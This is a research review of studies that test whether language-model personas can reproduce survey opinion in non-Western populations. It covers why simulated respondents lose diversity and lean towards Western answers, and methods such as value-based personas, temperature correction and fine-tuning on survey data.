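In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) tested personas against a high-quality Chilean survey, for which the Centro de Estudios Públicos interviewed 1,482 randomly selected people face to face in August and September 2024. They cite work by Santurkar and colleagues, Qu and Wang (2024) and others on the risk that synthetic samples distort subgroups or lean to one side on contentious issues.

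Each persona copied one respondent's region, age, sex, education, social class and occupation, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. A second version added political interest and ideology. Four models answered 16 questions on the economy, politics, democracy, President Gabriel Boric and trust in institutions. The researchers measured how often the answers matched, and also calculated an F1 score:

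F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often the real person gave a particular answer, such as "no confidence", when their persona gave it. Recall is how often the persona gave that answer when the real person did.

On some of the trust questions, accuracy and F1 were both above 0.90. Results were much worse on other questions, including one about the state of the economy. The personas matched people aged 45 to 59 best.

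A score above 0.90 is surprisingly high, since the Americans in Park and colleagues' study repeated their own answers less consistently than that. The score is probably so high because Chileans largely agree about some institutions, so always choosing the most common answer could score nearly as well. González-Bustamante and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy can mislead when one answer dominates. The result is also hard to generalise, because Wedgwood and colleagues found that naming a country hardly improved models' answers about trust in institutions.

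Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on SimBench, which includes two regional surveys that cover many more countries: Afrobarometer, which covered 39 African countries in its 2023 round, and Latinobarómetro, its Latin American counterpart. They found that models do best on standard survey questions about opinions and attitudes, and gave Afrobarometer as one of two examples. This is the most encouraging evidence about sub-Saharan Africa.

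However, the basic version of the test pools all of a survey's participants. The model predicts the combined answers from all those African countries, so a good score doesn't show that it can distinguish Ghanaians' answers from Kenyans'.

Hu and colleagues also tested narrower groups, using the questions on which those groups differed most. Scores fell by 9.9 points when the prompt described how religious people were, compared with 1.2 points for gender and 1.5 for age. These figures combine the two regional surveys with three others from Europe, the United States and elsewhere, so they do not measure the error in Africa or Latin America separately. The large drop for religiosity is consistent with the earlier finding that naming a country helps most on questions about religion, because a model can predict that Jordanians are religious overall without predicting how the most and least devout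 among them differ.

All the questions were in English, even where the interviewers had used other languages. People from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand supplied only 27.9 percent of the data, which is unusually low for this field. However, Hu and colleagues left out the Asian Barometer, the largest regional survey of Asian opinion they considered, because its licence did not allow them to redistribute the data.

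### Caste, ethnicity and religion in Asia

Research on caste in India has mostly measured prejudice in models. *Indian-BhED* (2023) is a set of 229 English examples, 123 on religion and 106 on caste. Each example pairs a stereotyped sentence with one that reverses the stereotype. Both sentences might describe a well-educated person, differing only in whether that person is a Brahmin, from the traditionally highest caste, or a Dalit, from the groups once called untouchable. Researchers can check which sentence the model rates as more likely. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) also deals with caste and religion.

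Such work gives good reason to distrust a Dalit persona, but it does not test one. A model could treat both sentences as equally likely and still misjudge what Dalits think about job quotas. To find out, researchers would have to compare the personas' answers with those of Dalit respondents. Wedgwood and colleagues compared models with real Indians, but only with those interviewed in Hindi, which leaves out most people in southern India.

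*Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) uses ethnicity and religion to predict survey answers, but it merges small ethnic groups into regional ones, which makes its results hard to apply to Indonesia. Its Southeast Asian group consists of Javanese people from Indonesia, Thais from Thailand, Kinh from Vietnam and Malays from Malaysia. Most Indonesians are Muslim and most Thais are Buddhist, so an accurate result for the whole group would not show that personas work for Indonesia. It would show even less about the many Indonesians who are not Javanese. The North African group likewise contains only Arabs, so it leaves out Berbers.

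China has better data. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) tests Chinese and American models on questions from Zuobiao, a survey of political opinion in China. One question asks whether traditional Chinese classics should be the basic teaching material for children, which a questionnaire written for Americans would be unlikely to include. In South Korea, *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) checks a panel of entirely invented people against a national survey on media use. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that an earlier study in Singapore found personas more accurate when they were "young, male, Chinese, and Christian".

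### Differences between countries

Only multi-country studies can show whether models capture differences between countries. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* covers 74 countries and 42 languages, and is probably the study of that size that Suchecki and Florès cite. Eight models predicted six economic preferences, such as patience and willingness to take risks, for about 70,000 real people. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to predict well-being, with profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries.

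In the study of economic preferences, the models matched country averages even less well than they matched individuals. This can happen when all the personas from a country are wrong in the same direction, because averaging then doesn't cancel out their errors as it usually does. Suppose the average patience score is 4 in one country and 6 in another, but personas average 5 in both. The personas may still reproduce the differences between young and old people within each country, and so partly match individuals, but they miss the difference between the countries completely.

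The models did better for countries with more developed economies and digital infrastructure. A country's population and its number of internet users made no clear difference. The study concludes that the models cannot replace representative surveys, but may help researchers form hypotheses and find flaws in a study's design. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, 2025) proposes a similarly limited use, piloting economic experiments before running them with groups that are hard to reach.

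The table separates the main failures in these tests from the questions researchers have hardly tested. It leaves out Turkey, where memorised survey results may explain some of the apparent success.

| Region | Comparison with people | Main failure found | Hardly tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | Policy views in Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar | Too little disagreement, and wrong effects for interventions | What people do, rather than what they report |
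| Bangladesh | Written explanations, and taxi drivers' lottery choices | Less complete and more cheerful answers, and too much caution | How closely personas match the spread of public opinion |
| India | Values of people interviewed in Hindi | Trust in institutions much too high | Opinions by caste, and speakers of other languages |
| China | Values, and lottery choices in Hong Kong and Nanjing | Public trust too low, and larger errors about risk with Chinese prompts | Differences between regions, and rural people |
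| Southeast Asia | Subgroups in Singapore | Lower accuracy outside a young, male, Chinese and Christian profile | Indonesia on its own, and its smaller ethnic groups |
| Latin America | A national survey in Chile, and pooled regional data | Accuracy that varies greatly between questions | Indigenous peoples |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Pooled regional data, and Kenya in a few studies | Kenya made to look too different when the prompt gives only the country | Most individual countries, and groups within them |

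## Why do simulated populations lose diversity and lean towards Western answers?

Simulated people usually disagree with one another less than real people do, and their answers are often closer to Western opinion than the answers of the people they represent. These two errors may have different causes.

Researchers have proposed three main causes. One is post-training, the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Another is that persona descriptions leave out most of what makes people differ. A third is that models learn from too little text by people outside the West. The table ranks them by strength of evidence.

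| Proposed cause | Evidence that it reduces variety | Evidence that it adds a Western lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Post-training | Strong: models usually vary less afterwards | Moderate: small models moved towards American opinion |
| 2. Descriptions that leave out too much | Strong, but the effect is too small to explain the worst cases | None |
| 3. Too little non-Western text | Weak | Suggestive, with several contrary results |

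### The same model before and after

Post-training usually starts with supervised instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference training follows, rewarding replies that people, or another model used in their place, rate more highly. If post-training reduces variety, a model's answers should be more varied before it than after. Researchers can test this because some developers publish their models at each stage.

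*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with three successive versions of Tulu 3, an assistant built from it. Each version answered six World Values Survey questions as respondents from 12 countries, for 10,000 answers in all. The personas were about 60 words long and described people's values as well as their demographics. The table shows the spread ratio, where 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as people's.

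| Version | Exact matches | Spread ratio, five WEIRD countries | Spread ratio, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After a final stage of reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Instruction tuning roughly halved the overall spread and raised accuracy by less than a point. It also created a large gap between WEIRD countries and the rest, which included Nigeria, Bangladesh and Indonesia.

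The base model also simulated people poorly. Its answers varied more than people's, and its average error was the largest of the four. Some of its variety was probably noise, which could easily be about as large for Nigeria as for Germany. The result therefore shows that instruction tuning removed variety, but not that the base model captured how Nigerians differ from one another. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, showed almost no gap between countries, so the gap isn't inevitable.

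Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on SimBench and found that the effect of post-training depends on how much people disagree. They measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly. Where nearly everyone agreed, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. On more divided questions, the base models did better.

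Post-training therefore both helps and harms simulation. Hu and colleagues estimate that it adds 6.5 points to the average score, probably because the models follow instructions better, and subtracts 1.7 by narrowing their answers. They asked the post-trained models to state percentages but read the base models' probabilities directly, so part of the difference may come from the method.

### Why training would favour one answer

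Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of variety to the ratings used in preference training. They argue that people prefer text that feels familiar, even when the alternative is just as good. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness.

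*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what this preference should do to a model:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(quality / β)

Here β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its base version, and γ is 1 plus the ratio of the strength of the raters' bias to β. When several answers are equally good, only the first part of the formula matters. Suppose a base model gives two such answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If γ is 3, these become 0.77 and 0.23. Opinion questions are especially prone to this effect because they have no correct answer that would favor one option over another.

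*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead attributes the problem to the penalty itself, which leads models to give majority opinions too much weight. Models trained with a modified penalty represented a wider range of viewpoints, so the penalty probably matters. Both explanations may be right.

Neither explains Ziaei's result, however, because most of the variety disappeared before preference training began. Other studies disagree about which stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Liu used TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so the difference may come from the type of question. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised training can make answers either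 more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. The evidence that post-training as a whole reduces variety is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any one stage does.

Models can also lose variety because developers train them to give respectable answers. Ziaei asked simulated respondents whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o and a version of Tulu 3 trained further on survey data both answered 1 for every respondent in every country. Real Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44 and varied widely. An assistant should condemn domestic violence, but these personas would mislead a researcher planning a campaign against it into thinking Kenya didn't need one. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that on questions about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often predicted people's answers less accurately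 than simply assuming that every answer was equally common.

### Moving towards American opinion

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested whether post-training also adds a Western lean. They used nine small models, all versions of Llama 2 or Mistral, and 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. The prompts named no country. For each model, they compared agreement with American opinion to agreement with opinion elsewhere.

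Before post-training, Llama 2 agreed with Americans 0.3 points more than with Jordanians, and afterwards 4.5 points more. The gap between its agreement with Americans and with Chinese people grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. It had agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans before post-training, but afterwards it agreed with Americans 3.5 points more. The other models showed similar trends, while agreement with Germans and Australians changed little relative to agreement with Americans.

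These shifts are modest, and the models are several generations old. The base models may also have resembled Nigerians partly by accident. If their answers were close to an even split, as in the earlier test with US census questions, they would match whichever country's answers were most evenly split.

The source of the lean towards Western answers is also unclear. The opinions of human raters may not explain it, because three of the four chat models learned from GPT-4's ratings instead. Ryan and colleagues examined the reward model that scored replies during preference training for one of them, Starling. The reward model ranked countries much as Americans do, with a correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup poll. But the chat model trained with those scores did not adopt this ranking, and its own stayed close to its base model's. Preference training may have little effect on subjects that its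 examples don't cover.

Instruction tuning can also shift different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how models weigh a culture's norms against a person's own preferences. Instruction tuning made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to put personal preferences first, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow cultural norms.

### What a description leaves out

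When a model predicts each persona's likeliest answer, the variety it loses depends on how much of the variation between people the description explains.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used regression to measure how much facts about a person, mostly demographic, explain their judgments of a text's toxicity, politeness, irony and similar qualities, separately from the effect of the text itself. These facts explained at most 10.6 percent of the variation in any of the ten datasets studied, and under 5 percent in seven of them. For politeness, the figure was 1.4 percent. By contrast, the facts in an American election survey explained 71.9 percent of the variation in how people voted in 2012, but that survey also recorded attitudes and behaviour, and American votes are unusually predictable.

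If a description explains a share R² of the variation, and every persona gives the average answer for its description, then

spread ratio = √R²

The ratio would be 0.85 for the American vote, 0.33 for the best-explained of the ten datasets and 0.12 for politeness. The same method can therefore keep most of the spread of human answers when simulating an American election, but would lose nearly all of it for a topic like politeness.

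Hu and Collier then had models predict answers to 21 election survey questions, varying how many facts they gave about each person. The personas did better when those facts explained more of the variation in human answers. One of the best models captured 81 percent of the variation that a regression fitted to the human answers could explain. But when the regression explained less than 10 percent of the variation, the personas often explained none.

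But thin descriptions can't explain the most extreme results. Ziaei calculated that the best single predictions from the 60-word personas would have an average spread ratio of about 0.31. After further training on survey answers, the most accurate version of Tulu 3 had a ratio of 0.70 to 0.87 for the five WEIRD countries. Its ratios for Kenya (0.25), Ethiopia (0.16) and Nigeria (0.11) were below 0.31, so its answers didn't reflect differences that the descriptions contained.

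A thin persona description leaves many answers open, but it need not reduce variety if the model plays each persona well instead of predicting its answer. Post-training makes the model less likely to do this, because it pushes the model towards one of the possible answers. Thin descriptions and post-training therefore make each other's effects worse.

### Arabic text and Egyptian answers

If a lack of non-Western training text causes the Western lean, a model's answers should be closer to Egyptians' answers after training on more Arabic text. They might also be closer when the questions are in Arabic, if that brings out what the model learned from Arabic text.

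*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) tested both predictions with 30 questions from the World Values Survey. The study matched 303 Egyptians with 303 Americans by sex, age, class, education and marital status, then had four models answer as each person. To focus on cultural differences, it left out questions on which a matched pair had given the same answer. The table shows the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's, with partial credit for near misses.

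| Model | Egyptians, asked in English | Egyptians, asked in Arabic | Americans, asked in English | Americans, asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat (mainly English) | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| AceGPT-Chat (LLaMA-2-Chat with more Arabic) | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| mT0-XXL (many languages) | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

All four models matched Americans better than Egyptians, whichever language the researchers used. Arabic prompts improved the match with Egyptians for three models but worsened it for LLaMA-2-Chat, perhaps because its training data included too little Arabic. mT0-XXL matched Americans better in Arabic than in English, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

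Comparing LLaMA-2-Chat with AceGPT-Chat is the best test because AceGPT-Chat is the same model with further training on Arabic and English. AceGPT-Chat matched Egyptians 4.8 points better than LLaMA-2-Chat when prompted in Arabic. When prompted in English, it matched them 1.8 points worse by this measure, although it gave more exact matches, and its match with Americans fell by 9.3 points. The extra training weakened the American lean more than it improved the simulation of Egyptians. mT0-XXL, the model with the most balanced mix of languages, matched Egyptians no better than LLaMA-2-Chat.

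AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the models matched people of higher class and education more closely. This fits the hypothesis, since these people probably write more of the text online. But the models also matched older people better than younger ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the match depended mainly on how much each group writes online.

In a later paper, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad placed models from American, European and Chinese developers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Every model they could place fell in the half that stresses self-expression. Two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-6B, scored 3.38 and 3.28 on that axis, close to GPT-4o's 3.66. Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place a smaller version of AceGPT because it refused to answer the question about national pride.

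A developer's location is only a rough guide to a model's training data, since Chinese companies may also train on a lot of English text. The measurements were also noisy. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* reports that, for 42 percent of the usable combinations of model and question, changes in wording and random variation mattered more than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

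A lack of non-Western training text is a plausible cause of the Western lean, but this explanation has not been well tested. A decisive test would train otherwise identical models on different mixes of text and compare their survey answers, which no one has yet done.

### Why more randomness doesn't bring people back

If a simulation has too little variety, an obvious remedy is to make the model's choices more random. Temperature controls this. If p is the probability the model gives an answer, software at temperature T uses

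p(T) = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum covers all the possible answers. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest answer, and higher ones make the probabilities more equal.

Raising the temperature moderately does little when a model is already nearly certain. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 lowers that probability only to about 0.95. Ziaei raised the temperature of two models trained on survey data from 0, which always selects the most likely answer, to 1. This changed only 3.7 percent of one model's answers and 7.1 percent of the other's, and the spread ratios rose by no more than 0.03.

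Real variety comes mostly from different people holding different views. Higher temperatures would only make each persona's answers more random, without giving the model any information about who holds which view. Suppose a country is half rural and half urban, and 90 percent of rural people but only 10 percent of urban people say "yes", which makes 50 percent overall. In a simulation, every persona says "yes" with a probability of 0.98. At a very high temperature, each persona's answer approaches a coin toss. The national total is then right, but rural and urban personas answer alike, and half of them would give a different answer if asked again.

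### Forty Turkish personas, one popular choice

Özkan's July 2026 study shows how these problems combine in a non-Western population. Özkan built a persona from each of the 2,414 Turkish respondents to the latest World Values Survey, using the person's demographics, real answers about values and a short first-person description. About 77 percent of the personas had a unique set of values, so the personas themselves were varied.

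Özkan then compared two ways of simulating how Turks would react to a scenario with several possible choices. In one, 40 personas each made a choice, and Özkan pooled the choices. In the other, the model estimated in a single reply how the whole population's choices would be distributed. The table gives averages over four scenarios, each run five times with an open Qwen model.

| | Personas asked one by one | Whole distribution requested |
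|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the most popular option | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Entropy (higher means more varied) | 0.77 | 1.46 |

The total variation distance between the two results was 0.44. A second model, GLM-5.2, gave a similar result. The comparison shows that the same model describes a population very differently depending on how a researcher asks. Özkan had no human answers to these scenarios, so the comparison can't show that 0.36 was right.

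In a larger set of 16 scenarios, the personas agreed most when one choice sounded sensible or morally right. They differed more when the choice involved a trade-off, such as price against comfort. But they also agreed on matters of taste, and on one food question 96 percent chose the same option.

The same tendency appeared when personas had to act. In a simulated flight booking from Istanbul to Berlin, 80 percent of 60 personas took the cheapest option. Income made some difference, with 32 percent of high-income personas paying for comfort compared with 7 percent of middle-income ones. Özkan had first tested whether personas bought a meal more often on long flights, and two models seemed to ignore flight length. But the long flight also cost ten times as much, which left little money for a meal. When Özkan corrected this, both models responded to flight length, though GLM-5.2 did so only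 weakly.

### Asking for the whole distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a method that asks a model for a distribution of responses. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke. A post-trained model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but when asked for a distribution, its most typical reply is itself a varied list. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with ordinary prompts, and about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. This suggests that post-training hides much of a model's variety without erasing it.

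Özkan tried the method on Turkish survey questions with models from three families. It brought the answers 7 to 10 points closer to people's on a 100-point scale. But the spread ratio rose from between 0.40 and 0.56 to between 1.26 and 1.37, which means the simulated population went from disagreeing too little to disagreeing too much. The error was in the same direction in all three families, so a researcher might be able to correct for it, but would need some human data to know by how much.

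Two other changes failed. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 left the spread ratio at about 0.5. Giving the personas backstories worsened the match by 10 to 11 points and reduced the ratio to between 0.20 and 0.37, which agrees with the evidence against invented biographies.

### Simulated or remembered?

To test whether the model was reasoning about Turks or recalling published results, Özkan changed details in the prompt. The average opinion moved by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale after a relevant change, which is consistent with reasoning, but it moved by 1.49 points after an irrelevant one, so the model may just have been reacting to new wording. Özkan ran only a few such tests, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

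The model's predictions for Turkish subgroups were also less accurate than the national figures it recalled. Özkan concludes that the method gives good national totals, but that recall and sensitivity to wording could explain its apparent success with subgroups.

Özkan removed party preference from the personas and had models predict the result of a past national election from people's values. When asked for the whole distribution, the model came within a total variation distance of 0.051 of the official result, closer than the survey respondents' own reports of their votes, at 0.095. But the result was widely published before the model's training ended, so the model had probably memorized it.

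When the personas voted one by one, the largest party received 88.0 percent of the vote, compared with its true share of 42.6 percent. The total variation distance was 0.454, equal to the overestimate for that party, so the personas overestimated no other party. Özkan found a similar collapse in every model tested.

Thin descriptions were part of the problem, even though these personas included real values. Votes in this election depended heavily on identity and on the candidates, which the survey did not cover. Supporters of two ideologically distinct parties could give nearly the same answers about values, so the model could not tell them apart. It predicted the most likely vote for most of them instead of dividing them between the parties.

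Özkan also built personas from five of each respondent's values and tested them on ten other attitudes. These personas came 2.9 to 3.6 points closer to the human answers than personas with only demographics did. Recall of national totals can't easily explain that gain, because a model could use those totals for both kinds of persona. The values themselves must have helped, though only a little.

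## Which methods bring simulations closer to underrepresented populations?

Researchers have tried two main ways of improving simulations of people in countries such as Ghana. One is to describe people's own values in the prompt, so that the model relies less on what it associates with the country's name. The other is fine-tuning, or training the model further on real survey answers. Both usually reduce errors, often most for the countries that models had simulated least accurately. But both need human data, ideally from the population being simulated, and fine-tuning for one group can make simulations of another less accurate.

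### Values in place of a country's name

Abels and colleagues build their value personas from the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. These cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the qualities children should learn, and whether free speech matters more than order and steady prices. A language model writes one sentence for every possible answer, so a respondent's ten answers become a ten-sentence persona. The researchers then sample respondents at random from a country and average the model's answer probabilities over their personas. Because each persona copies a real respondent's answers, combinations of values are about as common in the simulation as in the survey.

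Abels and colleagues tested the method in Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan, and in the United Kingdom as an example of a WEIRD country. Twelve models from the Gemma, Qwen, Ministral, GPT and Gemini families answered 35 other questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as health, military rule and trust in the police. For comparison, the models also answered as a typical human, as a typical person from the country, and as people with particular demographic traits.

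Value personas had the smallest error for most combinations of model and country. The simpler prompts did fairly well for the United Kingdom and much worse for less familiar countries. Value personas helped most in those countries, including Ghana, which greatly narrowed the accuracy gap between countries. Error was measured as the distance between the simulated and real average answers, so a small error is little evidence that a simulation is accurate for individuals or for groups within a country.

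Adding a nationality to the prompt strongly affected demographic personas but only modestly affected value personas, which suggests that the value descriptions already contained much of the information a country's name adds. Describing values in sentences also worked much better than giving the model a respondent's raw answers as examples.

To use such a persona, a model only has to have learned which opinions tend to go together, for example that people who consider God very important usually attend services more often. It doesn't need information about what Ghanaians believe. The predictions can still be wrong, because opinions combine differently from place to place. All ten questions helped on average, but the one on free speech and order improved predictions for Japan and Sweden and worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

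Some of the test questions were also similar to the ones used to build the personas. An answer about the importance of God helps the model predict an answer about the importance of religion, and an answer about petitions helps it predict answers about boycotts and demonstrations. This overlap can't explain the whole improvement, because value personas did better than country prompts on most questions. But the gain will probably be smaller for topics further from these values, such as farming or mobile banking.

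### Real respondents and invented combinations

The sampling step matters as much as the choice of values. The audit in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* used a similar set of World Values Survey variables, but created a persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations instead of sampling real people. A model then invented a name, age, occupation and country for each persona.

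This treats every combination as equally common, even those that are rare in real life. It also lets the model determine who holds which values. More than a third of the personas were city-dwelling Europeans with higher education, and the most common country was the United States. The researchers compared the personas' answers with those of people from the same continent and type of settlement who had the same level of education. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement averaged about 0.8 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.84 across the 45 groups.

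The paper acknowledges that its personas show what is possible but not how probable it is. They are useful for studying how a model reacts when one value changes. They can't be used to estimate what a country thinks unless someone first weights the combinations by how common they are, which again requires a survey.

### More variety without a different average

Value personas vary more than personas with only a country's name, but still much less than people do. Raising the temperature would spread their answers out, but it would usually also pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for this with the formula

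qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k, rₖ is that answer's number on the scale, T is the temperature, and qₖ is the corrected probability. β is chosen so that the average stays the same: Σ qₖrₖ = Σ pₖrₖ.

To see where the formula comes from, let sₖ be the probabilities after the temperature change. The aim is to find the distribution closest to s that still has the original average. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qₖ log(qₖ / sₖ). Minimising it with one multiplier, β, for the average and another, λ, to make the probabilities sum to 1 gives

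log(qₖ / sₖ) + 1 − β rₖ − λ = 0

Solving for qₖ gives sₖ × exp(β rₖ), times a constant. A positive β moves probability towards higher answers, and a negative β moves it towards lower ones. Since the average always rises with β, only one value of β restores it, and a computer can find that value quickly.

Suppose a model gives the four answers to a question, numbered 1 to 4, probabilities of 5, 10, 70 and 15 percent. At T = 2, the formula first takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This lowers the average answer from 2.95 to 2.79. Setting β to about 0.2 returns the average to 2.95.

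| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% | 2.95 | 0.67 |
| T = 2 only | 12.7% | 17.9% | 47.4% | 22.0% | 2.79 | 0.93 |
| T = 2 and β = 0.2 | 8.7% | 15.1% | 48.7% | 27.5% | 2.95 | 0.88 |

Abels and colleagues set T for each question to the value that worked best on all the other questions. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones. Verbalized Sampling also adds variety, but it added too much in Özkan's Turkish test. The Abels method uses human answers to avoid that problem.

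The correction doesn't change the average, so it can't fix one that is wrong. It has no effect on yes-or-no questions, because the average alone determines the shares of yes and no answers. It also can't help when every persona gives the lowest possible answer, 1, because the average can only be 1 if everyone answers 1. This happened with GPT-4o's simulated Kenyans when they were asked whether a man may beat his wife.

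### Learning from other countries' surveys

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models to predict what share of a country's respondents choose each answer to a survey question. If 15 percent of Andorrans are very interested in politics, the training pushes the model's probability for that answer towards 0.15.

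The training data covered 46 countries and 150 questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers left out eight African countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia, and a set of questions on politics. They also repeated the tests with a randomly chosen country instead of the correct one, to show how much the model relies on the country's name. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A score of 1 means the simulated and real distributions are identical.

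| Test | Before training | After training, random country named | After training, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

Training helped a great deal in African countries the model had never trained on. But about three quarters of the gain on familiar questions remained when the prompt named a random country instead of the correct one. The model had mostly learned how people around the world answer each question, and only a little about how people in a particular country, such as Kenya, differ from everyone else. Even after training, predictions varied less between countries than people's answers do.

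The models had more trouble with new questions than with new countries. On new questions, training on a country's other answers didn't seem to matter, since none of the seven models did better on the 46 training countries than on the African ones. The training also carried over to a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes, where Llama's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 in ten of the training countries.

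Cao and colleagues advised against using any of these models to simulate survey results, with or without the extra training. The models are old and small by today's standards, but the random-country test is still a good way to check whether a model has learned about a country or only about a question.

### From separate answers to whole respondents

A model trained on one question at a time can match the totals for every question and still produce simulated people whose answers are inconsistent with each other. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) train two models to avoid this. The first estimates the share of people who choose each answer. The second learns from complete questionnaires and generates each answer based on the simulated person's earlier ones. Software then selects from the second model's questionnaires so that the totals match the first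 model's estimates.

Suppose the second model produces questionnaires with two yes-or-no questions. In 50 percent of them both answers are yes, in 30 percent both are no, and each of the two mixed patterns makes up 10 percent, so each question gets 60 percent yes. If the first model estimates 50 percent yes for each question, the software gives less weight to questionnaires with two yeses and more to those with two noes, until each group makes up about 40 percent. The software never changes an answer inside a questionnaire, so people who say yes to one question still usually say yes to the other.

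The researchers tested this on a set of questions about values from the European Social Survey. They measured the links between answers with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people answer related questions alike and close to 0 when their answers are unrelated. These are the errors for Qwen3.5-9B in countries that were not in the training data:

| Method | Error in answer shares (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
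|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.084 | 0.625 |
| Trained on single questions | 0.014 | 0.493 |
| Trained on questions in a fixed order | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| Two models combined | 0.014 | 0.028 |

Training on single questions almost eliminated the error in the totals but left the simulated people incoherent. Combining the two models fixed both problems. New questions were harder, as in the study by Cao and colleagues. The combined method's error in answer shares was 0.024 for new questions in familiar countries and 0.038 when the countries were new too.

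Huang and colleagues also trained a model on only 1,000 respondents. On new questions, the error in answer shares rose to 0.054, not far below the untrained model's 0.073, but the error in alpha was only 0.066. A model trained on a small survey may therefore learn which opinions go together before it learns how common each one is. A similar test on teachers in several countries gave much the same ranking of methods. Neither test shows how well a model trained on Europeans would predict the links between Ghanaians' opinions, which may be quite different from the links between Europeans' opinions.

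### New combinations of people in Singapore

Fine-tuning can also target groups within a country. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* divides the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey into 98 groups, each defined by one or two of sex, age, ethnicity and religion. The models had to predict each group's most common answer to each of 214 questions. GPT-4.1, the best model without fine-tuning, was right 57.4 percent of the time.

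Training seven small models on 50 of the groups, such as "Muslim" or "Malay women", raised their average accuracy on the other 48, such as "Malay, Muslim", from 45.0 to 62.4 percent. Sailor2, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, improved from 35.6 to 72.0 percent, well above GPT-4.1. Phi-4-mini improved by only 2.9 points.

These groups were only partly new to the models. Nearly all Malays in Singapore are Muslim, so training on both "Muslim" and "Malay women" already gave a model most of what it needed for "Malay, Muslim". The training data also included all the test questions, and on 49 of them every group had the same most common answer. A model could therefore gain a lot by memorising the most common Singaporean answer to each question. Comparing the trained models with a rule that always gives that answer would show how much they learned about the groups.

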